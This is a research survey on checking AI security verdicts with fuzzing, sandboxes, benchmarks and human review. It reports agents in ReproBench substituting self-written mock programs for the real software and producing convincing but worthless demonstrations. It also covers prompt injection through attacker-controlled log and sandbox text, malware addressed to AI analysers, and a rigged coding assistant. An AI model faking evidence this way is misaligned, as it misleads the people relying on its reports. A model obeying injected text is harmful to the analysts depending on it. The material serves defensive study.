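In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a study of a US government competition for automated bug-finding systems, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how well fuzzing works without a language model. They ran a fuzzer on the 63 vulnerabilities the organisers had planted, with 16 processor cores for each harness and up to six hours per attempt. In three attempts, it found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Many of the Java programs expect structured input such as XML, and a fuzzer's random changes usually break that structure. Several of the planted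 vulnerabilities also made a program run very slowly or use up its memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

Fuzzing can also take a long time to find flaws. Wang and colleagues cite research on OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service for open-source software, in which the median time to reveal a vulnerability was 324 days. A weekend of fuzzing that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a program has no flaws.

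High coverage can also be misleading. In `read_document`, the requests for `may.txt` and `../../etc/passwd` together execute every line and both outcomes of the check, yet neither reveals the flaw. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss it even if it requested the private file, because opening the wrong file doesn't crash anything. The harness therefore has to crash with an error whenever the function tries to open a file outside the folder.

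### When a model writes the test

Having the model that made the claim write the harness saves tedious work, but if the code has misled that model, the test may repeat the mistake. After wrongly reporting that `read_document` checks paths properly, the model might test that it refuses `../../etc/passwd` but never try a neighbouring folder. It might test the wrong property, such as whether the function returns the correct text for a valid name. It might also fail to create the private folder and then treat "file not found" as a refusal. Each of these tests produces a real log, which makes the wrong conclusion more convincing than the original summary.

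A model may not run the right program. In *ReproBench*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the catalogue number of a known vulnerability in a router, camera or similar device and asked them to reproduce it. The agents had to find the device's software, get it running on another computer and trigger the flaw. In 204 of 450 runs (45.3%), they instead wrote a stand-in, such as a short program with the same kind of flaw, and demonstrated the flaw in that. The results often looked convincing, with valid crash signals and a coherent report. In 14 of the 15 runs on one Xiaomi vulnerability, the agents assumed the device's software was unavailable and wrote a mock server. In the other run, the agent checked and found the software on Xiaomi's public download server.

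A stand-in that a model writes from its own understanding of the code can only confirm that understanding. The flaws in ReproBench were real, so the agents were right that they existed even when the demonstrations were worthless. But if a model has misunderstood manipulated code, its stand-in would reproduce the misunderstanding. The 45.3% is not an estimate for ordinary code review, because device software is unusually hard to run and the study did not use manipulated code. He and colleagues also found that stronger models did not necessarily use stand-ins less often, so a better model may not solve the problem.

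He and colleagues credited the agents with running the program or triggering the flaw only when the evidence came from the real software. A review team can apply the same rule by having a fixed script start the program, record exactly which file it ran and save the raw log. The script should also compare the log with the prediction, so no model has to interpret the result.

A second model can write the test without access to the first model's interpretation, which keeps the first model's misunderstanding out of the test. Preferably, it should be given only the requirement ("open nothing outside `/srv/docs`") and the way to call the function, so that comments and familiar routines in the code can't influence it. Without the code, it can't target particular branches, so a fuzzer should supply additional inputs. The second model may also produce the same textbook attacks as the first.

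Another option is to run the code alongside a reference implementation, a trusted version of the same routine, and look for inputs on which the two differ. This suits familiar-pattern deception well, because a well-known routine usually has a standard version. For `read_document`, Python's path library can work out where a path really leads and whether it is inside the folder. The reference provides the expected answer for each input, but the inputs must still include one that leads to the neighbouring folder. A reference written by a model is less reliable. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, several coding agents independently calculated the wrong circle, so two of their programs could agree on a wrong answer.

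A team can also check its tests by planting an error. If someone deletes the path check from a copy of `read_document` and every test still passes, the tests can't detect the problem they are supposed to rule out.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Zhang and colleagues studied the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours searching real open-source C and Java projects for vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers had planted most of the vulnerabilities, which were new but modelled on past flaws.

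Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a vulnerability counted only if an input could crash the program through one of the supplied harnesses. The crash had to be reliably reproducible, and its cause had to be in the project, not the harness. To judge a repair, the organisers rebuilt the program, ran its functional tests and then tried the crashing inputs from every team as well as their own.

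DARPA announced the results in August 2025. According to its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). DARPA first gave the total as 70, so the 77% and 61% reported at the time are out of date. The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, though Zhang and colleagues later put the number at 25. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in a follow-up programme, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

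The systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities that fuzzing alone had missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to language models. These included flaws behind encoded text and symbolic links, which are file-system entries that redirect to another location. `read_document` also has a symbolic-link weakness because it checks the path as written, not where a link leads. A harness that creates no links would not reveal it. The fuzzer and all seven systems missed two vulnerabilities in the data-transfer tool curl because these required calculations such as encryption, in which the language models kept making mistakes.

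DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* specifies that this is the cost per success, which can be a crashing input, a repair, a correct assessment of a bug report or a bundle linking such results. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct vulnerabilities in DARPA's count. The $5,000 figure is a better guide than $152 to what it cost to find a new flaw, although it includes the cost of repairs and of seven systems searching the same code, so one team working alone might pay less.

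The lack of a witness input proves little, as one of the tasks shows. The organisers sent the systems 13 bug reports, eight correct and five false, in the format that static analysers use. Three teams relied mainly on crashing inputs, so their systems could confirm a report but had no way to reject one. Two of these teams made no mistakes, although one assessed only one report. The third wrongly matched its inputs to two of the false reports. Two other teams let a language model judge the reports. Their systems could assess all 13 and got 10 and 9 right.

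Repairs have the same problem, since a program that no longer crashes on the witness input may still contain the flaw. Zhang and colleagues gave the crashing inputs to two AI repair tools, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had two people review the repairs that passed every automatic check. The reviewers found 20 of 53 repairs from one tool (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other (46%) to be wrong. Some only suppressed the symptom, for instance by putting a fixed limit on an endless loop. Others changed what the program did in ways that its tests didn't cover. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, calls a repair that passes such checks only "likely correct".

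### Benchmarks that require a working input

CyberGym applies a similar rule to known flaws. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 C and C++ projects. An agent receives a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts only if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one, which rules out most crashes with an unrelated cause.

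The best agents succeeded on about 20% of these tasks in 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions, which compares published scores, lists a score of 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, taken from a document Anthropic published in April 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic ran its own test and some of the earlier scores cover only 300 of the tasks. Even so, producing a witness input for a known flaw has clearly become much easier.

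Triggering a flaw is harder without a description of it, and a reviewer whose model has just called the code safe has no description. In the CyberGym tests, GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in about 9% of cases with the description and 3.5% without it. More recent agents also had mixed results when nobody told them what to look for. In MobileCybench, the best agent without access to the source code violated at least one security property in 53.8% of the apps when it controlled a malicious app on the same phone, and in 16.7% when it attacked from outside through an ordinary user account.

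AIxCC and CyberGym measure how well a system can find and trigger flaws, not whether it can resist manipulated code. CyberGym's flaws come from the history of real projects, and AIxCC's organisers designed theirs to resemble real ones. Their rules give some protection against false alarms, because a deceptive comment can't make an input crash a program that has no flaw. They give less protection against misses, because a comment that persuades the system a function is safe may stop it from ever testing that function and triggering a crash.

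### Code that won't run and flaws that don't crash

Running code to test a claim requires instruments, harnesses and inputs that cover enough of the code's behaviour. This is one reason Bernstein and colleagues assume a defender who doesn't run the code. AIxCC's organisers supplied the harnesses and a standard way to build each project, but the systems still had problems. The network analyser Wireshark has 4.9 million lines of code, and its 47 harnesses took up 455 MB each, enough to fill a machine's disk or memory. Some other projects used non-standard build tools, which stopped several systems from starting properly.

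Outside a competition, the code may not build, as Li and colleagues found with almost half of the Java vulnerabilities they collected. A team may have only one file from a larger program, or lack a library, a database or the hardware the code needs. In ReproBench, 93 of the 450 runs (20.7%) failed because the agents had the right program but couldn't get it to run properly. The agents triggered the flaw in the real software for only 8 of the 150 combinations of model and vulnerability.

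A team can replace a missing component with a simple substitute, as the agents did in four of the 16 successful ReproBench runs. But the substitute may change the behaviour under test. If a harmful branch depends on a licence server's reply, a substitute that always sends the same reply may never trigger it. When the code won't run, the pipeline should record "not tested" instead of "no problem found".

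Some flaws appear only on certain runs. One of the planted vulnerabilities in AIxCC crashed the program only on the second execution. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems tried it once and discarded a valid finding. Race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, are even harder to catch. `read_document` has one, because another program could replace the file with a link after the check but before the function opens it. If a race goes wrong once in 1,000 runs, 100 runs have only about a 10% chance of showing it, and raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 runs.

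Many harmful programs never crash, so a sanitizer won't flag them. To prove that someone can get past a login, for example, a tester has to compare what the program allows with and without a valid password. A log of network connections can reveal that a program copies every document to its author's server, provided the program behaves the same way under observation. The log can't show whether the owner of the documents agreed to the copying.

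## Observing code that may be malicious

The tests in the previous section assume that code behaves the same way whether or not anybody is testing it. Malware authors know that analysts run suspicious files, and some write programs that do nothing harmful during analysis. Running a program can still prove that it steals passwords, but a run with no harmful behaviour is much weaker evidence that the program is safe.

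### What a sandbox records

An analyst studies a suspicious program's behaviour by running it in a sandbox, usually for a few minutes. Separate monitoring software records which files the program reads and changes, which other processes it starts and which network addresses it contacts. Some sandboxes also save a copy of the memory. This helps with programs that arrive encrypted, because they must decrypt their code into memory before running it.

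The analyst can then compare the record with the model's interpretation. Suppose a model has read a program and describes it as an offline tool that turns invoices into a spreadsheet:

| Model's interpretation | Sandbox record | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a spreadsheet | New spreadsheet in the output folder | Agrees |
| Starts no other programs | Command shell started twice | Contradicts |
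| Works offline | 40 KB sent to an unfamiliar server | Contradicts |
| Doesn't mention passwords | Browser's password file opened | Missing from the interpretation |

Someone can write a comment in the source saying that the program never uses the network, but the comment can't change a recorded network connection. Observation also helps with obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to read. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged Python packages from their code alone, with an accuracy of 96.72% on ordinary packages and 68.58% on obfuscated ones, where it raised 637 false alarms. If an obfuscated program makes a network connection during the run, the record still shows it.

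A contradiction proves that the interpretation was wrong or incomplete, but it doesn't prove that the program is malicious. The invoice tool, for example, might contact a server to check for updates. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless Windows program that Google's Gemini 3 Pro flagged partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. A rule for the same behaviour matched 158 of 7,006 harmless programs (2.3%).

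### How much a quiet run proves

Harmful code may stay inactive because it has detected a virtual machine or an analysis tool, or because it is waiting for a particular date or a command from its operator. ESET reports that in other recent attacks UAC-0099, the group behind GuardBreaker, has checked for analysis tools such as Wireshark. Check Point Research describes a 2025 sample that combined several sandbox checks with text addressed to an AI analyser. A program can also be inactive by accident, for example because it crashed or its operator's server has gone offline.

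Bayes' rule gives the probability that a file is malicious after a quiet run:

P(M | Q) = P(Q | M) P(M) / [P(Q | M) P(M) + P(Q | H) P(H)],

where M means that the file is malicious, H that it is harmless and Q that the run was quiet. As an illustration, suppose that 20% of the files an analyst receives are malicious and that 95% of harmless files run quietly. The result then depends on how many malicious files also run quietly:

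| Malicious files that run quietly (illustrative) | Chance that a quiet file is malicious |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 19.1% |

In the first row a quiet run almost clears the file. In the last it hardly lowers the original 20%.

Nobody knows which row is realistic. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) collects earlier estimates of what share of malware tries to avoid analysis. One study found techniques aimed at a particular sandbox in 0.03% of 901,294 samples, and another found techniques against virtual machines in 81.40% of 883 samples. The studies looked for different techniques in different collections, so the figures don't really conflict, but neither is a safe basis for the calculation. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the team's sandbox can also bring the team's situation closer to the last row.

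Repeating the run is more useful if the date, the inputs or the type of machine changes. With the 40% figure, a second quiet run would lower the chance that the code is malicious from 9.5% to 4.2% if the two runs were independent. But a program that detected the sandbox the first time will probably detect it again under the same conditions, in which case the chance stays close to 9.5%.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) looked for malicious agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that give an AI agent a new ability. From 98,380 skills, the researchers selected 4,287 suspicious ones and ran them in several ways, including three to five runs with different inputs. They confirmed 157 as malicious, but this does not show that the other 4,130 are harmless.

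A pipeline should record "no harmful behaviour observed" instead of "benign". *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), a study of malware triage with language models, similarly argues that a triage system should be able to report uncertainty and escalate a file.

### Attacker's text in the record

The attacker controls much of the text in the record of a sample's run, including the names of the files it creates, the web addresses it requests and the messages it prints. If a language model summarises the record, this text gives the attacker a second chance to mislead the model. For example, a file called "security-update" may not be a security update, because the monitoring software establishes only that the sample created a file with that name.

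Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured this problem in security logs, where attackers control fields such as the requested web address. They generated artificial log entries and added misleading text to the malicious ones. GPT-4o mini then had to classify or summarise the entries, with 120 malicious entries in each test. The table shows how often the most effective kind of text for each task succeeded:

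| Defence | Malicious entries classified as benign, after false claims of authority | Misleading summaries, after text imitating the system's own output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 15% | 75% |
| Marking and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% |
| Marking and a fixed answer format | 33% | 38% |

Marking the fields as untrusted worked fairly well for classification but left most summaries misleading. A fixed format restricts what the model can answer, but the model can still pick the wrong option. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification, so a team that tests only those commands would overestimate its security.

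The misleading summaries usually left out the attack or played it down rather than calling it benign, so a search for the word "benign" would have missed most of them. The success rates come from one small, older model and artificial network logs, and may be quite different for a current model reading sandbox reports.

### Structured records and fixed rules

A safer pipeline separates the event from the attacker's wording. Software outside the sample records each event in fixed fields, such as time, process, type of action and destination. The pipeline marks any text from the sample as untrusted or replaces it with a neutral label such as "file 3". Fetterman recommends treating such text as evidence and never as an instruction. SentinelLabs, which analysed macOS.Gaslight, goes further and advises developers of AI triage tools to be prepared to keep hostile content out of the model altogether,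 according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Fixed rules should determine the response to the most serious events. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a checkpoint for downloaded AI components that can use records of attempted network connections, suspicious new processes and unexpected file changes. For the invoice tool, a rule could block any program that reads a password file and then sends data to an unknown server. The model could explain the alarm to the analyst but should not be able to cancel it.

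In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox for agent skills. When a skill tries to read a secret, the sandbox supplies a marker instead and follows it through files, processes and the agent's text. The sandbox raises an alarm if marked data goes to an address that isn't on an approved list, or if the skill changes files outside permitted folders. Without the marker tracking, the share of harmless skills that set off alarms rose from 2% to 16%, because many of them use sensitive files or the network for legitimate reasons.

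Rules can also take account of where a piece of evidence came from. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, used an AI agent to run skills, so their records contained the agent's descriptions as well as observed events. They give a severe behaviour a base score of 100. If the run produced a direct record of it, the score stays at 100. If it appears only in an unsupported description, the score is multiplied by 0.45 and limited to 25. The total is

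S = min(100, e₁ + 0.1 × (e₂ + … + eₙ) + B),

where e₁ is the highest individual score and B is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent evidence. A few weak signs therefore add little to a serious one. The team did not test how much the results depend on these numbers. A language model also still gives the final verdict, so the score limits the attacker's influence without removing it.

### Verdicts with and without sandbox evidence

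Truong-Le and colleagues also ran one of the few direct comparisons. The same group of models judged 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills four times, and only the evidence changed:

| Evidence | Misses (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the skill | 26 | 21 |
| Contents and static findings | 52 | 3 |
| Contents and sandbox evidence | 17 | 5 |
| All three | 12 | 5 |

Sandbox evidence reduced both kinds of error. Static findings alone made the models much more cautious about raising an alarm, which doubled the misses.

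The comparison probably overstates the value of observed behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 operated the sandbox under instructions to skip harmful actions and record why, so the "sandbox evidence" included a second model's reading of the skill. The choice of samples may also have favoured the sandbox evidence, because half the malicious skills in the full collection came from MalSkillBench, which accepts generated samples only if they have already shown the expected behaviour in a sandbox.

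Ji and colleagues took 622 real malicious skills and made two further, disguised versions of each, one rewritten to avoid detection and one that hid the harmful part until the skill ran. An agent based on a DeepSeek model read each version and gave a verdict. The same kind of agent then ran each version in the sandbox, where fixed rules determined the verdict.

| Version | Caught by the model reading | Caught by the sandbox rules |
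|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| Rewritten | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| Hidden until run | 56.6% | 90.5% |

Running the original skills worked only slightly better than reading them. A scanner from Cisco did better than either method, catching 98.6% of the originals, but it caught only 10.1% of the rewritten versions. The sandbox's main advantage was that disguising the skills hardly affected its results. It also raised no false alarms in a separate test on harmless skills packaged in the same way as the hidden ones, while the reading model flagged 38% of them.

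The 622 skills exclude 81 whose harmful behaviour the team could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If those counted as misses, the detection rate for the original versions would fall from 87.6% to about 77.5%. Most of the misses among the 622 happened because the agent read a harmful instruction but didn't follow it. In other cases, the skill needed a server or account that was missing, or the run exceeded the 15-minute limit.

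Saul and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on sandbox reports for Windows programs, 500 on malware and 500 on harmless files. The model caught 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the harmless files. If one file in a hundred were malicious, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false. It refused to answer in 0.3% of cases, and every refusal was on malware, which supports treating a refusal as a reason to escalate.

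Saul and colleagues got better results by having Gemini write detection rules in advance. They discarded any rule that matched a harmless file in their training collection. Their full system combined these rules with a conventional classifier of static features and asked Gemini only when the two disagreed. In a much larger test, it caught 96.4% of malware and flagged 0.03% of harmless files, compared with 93.6% and 0.10% for the classifier alone. The malware the rules missed mostly had very short reports, often because it had apparently detected the sandbox or crashed. Static features were still available for those files.

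None of these experiments separately tests the defence against false claims aimed at a model. The disguises in Ji and colleagues mainly hide the harmful part. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) did add false claims to compiled malware, in a study also called *ALIBI* but unrelated to the one on comments in C and C++. The claims changed 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 correct verdicts to "benign", but the model saw only static evidence. Sandbox evidence should help in such cases, since the claims did not change the programs' behaviour, but how much is untested.

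### Time and cost per file

In Ji and colleagues' tests, running skills in a sandbox took 153 seconds and about 14,100 tokens per skill, while reading them took 38 seconds and 2,600 tokens. Saul and colleagues report that sandboxing a Windows program can take five minutes or more.

In a rough price comparison, *MalCVE* (2025) reports that having a language model read a Java program cost about 3 cents, while the commercial services CrowdStrike Falcon and ANY.RUN charged $2 and $2.40 per file. At those prices, having the model read 1,000 files would cost about $30, and sending them all to one of the services would cost at least $2,000. Sending only 5% would cost $100 to $120, but the model should not be the only thing choosing those files, because it may have been misled.

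### Protecting the analyst's own systems

If an AI agent can run commands, a malicious file that manipulates it can do more than cause a wrong verdict. The agent may have access to source code, passwords and other computers on the network. Building a project can be as dangerous as running it, because installation and build scripts also run code. ESET warns that attackers could hijack an agent's calls to unpacking tools and use them to deliver malware. The agent's environment therefore has to stay isolated even if the agent does exactly what the attacker wants.

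The machine that runs the sample should contain no real credentials, including the language model's API key. The model can run elsewhere and exchange only commands and records with that machine. Fake credentials are useful as bait, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* planted fake access keys in every container.

Blocking all network connections protects other people's computers, but it may prevent a sample from showing any malicious behaviour. Simulated services can trigger that behaviour in some samples without letting their traffic out. Ji and colleagues allowed direct connections to the internet, which makes a run more realistic but could let a sample attack other people's computers. A team without a good reason to accept that risk should block outside connections by default.

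The team should also delete the machine after each sample and start again from a clean copy, so that one file can't affect the results for the next. Containers, which all three skill-testing teams used, share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw there could let the sample escape. A separate virtual machine is a stronger barrier. The records should go to storage that the sample can't change.

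Telling an agent to avoid dangerous actions does not isolate it. Truong-Le and colleagues used a container but relied on such instructions to keep the agent from carrying out harmful steps, even though the agent was also reading the attacker's text. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) instead describes a tool that runs model-written code on logs in a sandbox that blocks network access, file changes and new processes. Even with these limits, text in the logs could lead the model to write harmless-looking code that passes the safety checks and returns the wrong results.

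## What human reviewers add and what they miss

A person can find out things that aren't in any log, such as whether the owner of some documents agreed to have them copied. But people overlook many vulnerabilities when they read code, and a model's answer can influence where they look. A reviewer's contribution depends on the job the team gives them and on what they see first.

### Three jobs for a reviewer

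A team can have a person read the code without seeing the model's answer. This takes the longest, but it makes the reviewer least likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

Checking each claim in the model's explanation against the code is quicker than reviewing the code from scratch, and it exposes variables or checks that the model invented. But if the explanation leaves out a harmful branch, it gives the reviewer no reason to look there.

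A person can also decide between checks that conflict. Suppose a model labels a file safe, but a static analyser reports that data from a web request reaches a file operation. The reviewer then only has to determine whether anything along that route makes the data safe. They should do this by reading the code or running a test, because picking the tool they generally trust more adds no new information.

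The team should record which of these jobs the reviewer did, because "reviewed by a human" can mean that somebody spent an hour on the code or that they read a summary and found it plausible.

### Knowing what the code is for

Some errors cannot be detected from the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives the example of a function that calculates part of a yearly insurance premium by always dividing by 365, although the industry convention is to count the actual days. In the paper's test, five functions each contained one planted error of this kind. The share of AI reviews that caught the error ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was. One function estimated interest rates with the wrong formula. In all five runs on it, the model's reviews flagged an assumption about sorting but marked the calculation as correct.

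Somebody who works in insurance or finance might notice these errors at once, but five functions are too few to show how often that would happen. A team can also write such conventions down so that a test or a model can check the code against them. This may be a better use of an expert's time than reading every file.

People and models also notice different things in ordinary code. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) collected 739 comments by human reviewers on 240 proposed changes and asked ChatGPT-4 to review the same changes. The model suggested about 2.4 times as many improvements as the reviewers but raised only 10% of the problems they had reported. About 40% of its additional comments pointed to real problems the reviewers had not mentioned. The 10% figure overstates the human advantage because the reviewers' own comments were the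 standard, and ChatGPT-4 is now an old model.

A reviewer can also ask the code's author why a spreadsheet tool opens the browser's password file. The answer is an unverified claim, and an attacker will have one ready, but asking may lead to evidence the reviewer can check, such as a written request for the feature or a colleague who remembers asking for it. Someone reviewing a malware sample usually has nobody to ask.

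### How often people find vulnerabilities

In an experiment published in 2013, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and no developer found them all. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater readiness to report flaws.

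Braz and three colleagues ran a larger experiment in *Less Is More* (2022), which is unrelated to the 2026 paper of that name on CodeQL queries. They asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review a code change with two planted flaws. One wrote sensitive personal data to a log. The other protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break quickly. Braz and colleagues assigned the participants at random to four sets of instructions:

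| Instructions | Participants | Found the data leak | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%. It also reports that the security instruction made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but eight is the odds ratio. The share of people who found at least one flaw tripled, from 24% to 72%. The checklists made no significant difference, even when tailored to the flaws in the code.

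Participants with no security instruction often said that they had been looking at something else, such as readability, and three said that finding the weak algorithm wasn't their responsibility. The experiment shows that what reviewers find depends heavily on what they think they are looking for. A model's verdict may well have a similar effect to the instruction, prompting reviewers to look for an attack if it is "suspicious" and discouraging them if it is "benign", but the experiment didn't test this.

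Even participants who were looking for security problems missed the data leak more often than they found it. Nobody had tried to hide either flaw, and both were of well-documented types. The participants may also have been more careful than most, since only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it. One reviewer reading a file and finding nothing is fairly weak evidence that the file is safe.

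### How a model's answer steers the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. Anchoring is a related tendency to keep later judgements close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who has just read that a file "converts invoices to a spreadsheet" may assume that an unexplained network call is part of the conversion.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for such effects in 72 reviews by 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long and contained planted problems. The developers did some reviews alone, some starting from a review by GPT-4, and some with a list of every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as a model's work.

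The developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had raised, but this doesn't show that they were too trusting, because many of those problems may have been real. The parts of the program they commented on are better evidence of anchoring. Developers who worked alone commented on widely varying parts, while those with an automated review mostly commented on the parts it had already flagged. Developers with a review found more minor problems than those working alone, but no more serious ones. They didn't save time either, even with the complete list, because they had to check each comment against the code.

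Most of the planted problems concerned how easy the code was to maintain, so the effect may differ in a security review. *First Come First Served* (2022) also describes an earlier experiment that provides evidence against anchoring. The researchers expected reviewers who saw an existing comment about one bug to overlook other types of bug, but the reviewers didn't. A full review may have a stronger effect than a single comment because it looks finished.

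In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), 58 people worked with a language model to recognise phishing messages or network intrusions. The model helped overall, with fewer false alarms for phishing and fewer missed intrusions. But its tone and how definite it sounded influenced whether people trusted it and changed their decisions. They also relied on it more in complex cases, so an attacker who has already misled the model could benefit from making the file complicated.

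People can also fail to notice that a model has been manipulated. In *Beware EviLLM* (2026), 21 people programmed with an assistant that an attacker had rigged to insert two vulnerabilities. Seventeen missed both. Only two reported anything odd, and one of them submitted the vulnerable code anyway. The other submitted clean code but blamed the oddity on leftover text in the clipboard. The participants were writing code and had no particular reason to suspect an attack, so a security reviewer would probably do better.

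One unchecked answer from a model can cause further errors. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a system in which a model links each code change to the problem it is meant to solve. If the change's author approves a wrong link without checking it, later steps summarise the change in the wrong context and may choose reviewers with the wrong expertise.

### Novices and experts with a model's help

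*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on people analysing unfamiliar programs with a model. The study covers reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. In it, 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs of about 450 lines, one with a language model's help and one without. They could not run either program. They then explained in writing how to access a protected file, and the researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8.

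Without a model, experts scored 4.79 on average and novices 3.12. Basque and colleagues then calculated an understanding rate by dividing each score by the time taken in minutes. With a model, the novices' rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, an increase of about 98% based on the unrounded rates, which left no significant difference between them and the experts. The experts' rate did not change significantly.

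An analyst can score points at a higher rate and still produce a worse analysis. Somebody who earns 2 points in 20 minutes has a rate of 0.1 points per minute, while somebody who earns all 8 points in 100 minutes has a rate of 0.08. The slower analyst is more useful to a security team, because the harmful behaviour may be in the part that the faster one never understood. One expert in the study similarly worried that novices with a model would get through many programs without really understanding them.

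Twenty of the 96 explanations contained a misunderstanding, ten written with a model's help and ten without. The model therefore didn't make errors more common, but it introduced a new kind. Three participants, all using a model, reported a buffer overflow (writing data past the end of its allotted memory) that didn't exist. The model had suggested it when they asked for vulnerabilities, and they spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions concerned. Basque and colleagues report that false vulnerability claims harmed some experts, but they don't say how many of these three were experts.

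Participants who used the model's vulnerability search more often tended to score lower. The search may have misled them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to it more. Several participants had stopped believing its results by the end. Those with experience of language models were more cautious and asked 20 questions per program, compared with 35 for the others, but their understanding was no better.

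Using a model also changed where the experts spent their time, which matters for familiar-pattern deception. They spent less than half as long on four functions that implemented standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, and at least three times as long on two custom ones. This makes sense if the code hasn't been tampered with, because models correctly named such standard functions 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. But if an attacker changed a comparison sign in a standard routine, the change would be in the code that the experts were now skimming. The study included no altered routines, so nobody knows how many the experts would have caught.

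### Code that misleads one reader or both

Human reviewers are most useful against manipulation that works on models but not on people. A command addressed to an AI reviewer may change the model's verdict, and a planted request may make it refuse, but a person who sees either has good reason to be suspicious. This protection works only if the person opens the file, because a reviewer who reads only the model's summary may never see the text that changed it.

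A plausible comment can mislead both a language model and a human reviewer, particularly if it describes code in another file that neither of them checks. A familiar routine can also mislead both, as in an Android driver whose bug got past a filter based on a language model and then a manual review.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, tested the effect of misleading names. They asked small language models to predict the output of 20 short functions and compared the results with those of 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier experiment. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the two most accurate models and for the students by experience:

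| Reader | Original names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 34.2% |
| Students, beginner | 34.2% | 26.3% |
| Students, intermediate | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| Students, expert | 40.5% | 55.6% |

Le and colleagues conclude that experts depend less on names than models do. If so, an experienced reviewer would be a good check on a model fooled by misleading names. But the percentages are consistent with experts giving 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with the misleading ones, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. Accuracy across all the students hardly changed, from 40.5% to 38.0%. The "experts" were undergraduates, so the result is weak evidence about professional security analysts.

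Some physical evidence suggests that the same code confuses people and models. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, recorded programmers' brain activity as they read. Signs of confusion tended to occur where the text was hard for a language model to predict. This doesn't mean that people and models would reach the same wrong answer. It also provides little evidence about altered routines, which cause trouble because they don't seem confusing.

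Other manipulations mislead human reviewers by making code look different from what the machine runs. In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson published Trojan Source, an attack in which an editor displays source code in a different order from the one read by the compiler, which translates the code into a program the machine can run. The attack uses invisible control characters, which exist because some languages are written from right to left. According to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), most compilers accept these characters inside comments and text strings. A reviewer could therefore read every line on the screen and approve a program that does something else. The paper adds that a person who approves an AI agent's commands has the same problem, because the command that runs may not be the one displayed.

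Toolmakers responded by making the characters visible or rejecting them. The Rust compiler began rejecting them in comments and strings by default in November 2021, the GCC compiler later added a warning, and GitHub now shows a notice above files that contain them. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a paper on language models, recommends comparing the raw file with a cleaned copy, raising an alarm if they differ, and showing hidden characters to the reviewer. These checks are easy to run and more reliable than a careful reader, who can't notice a character that isn't displayed.

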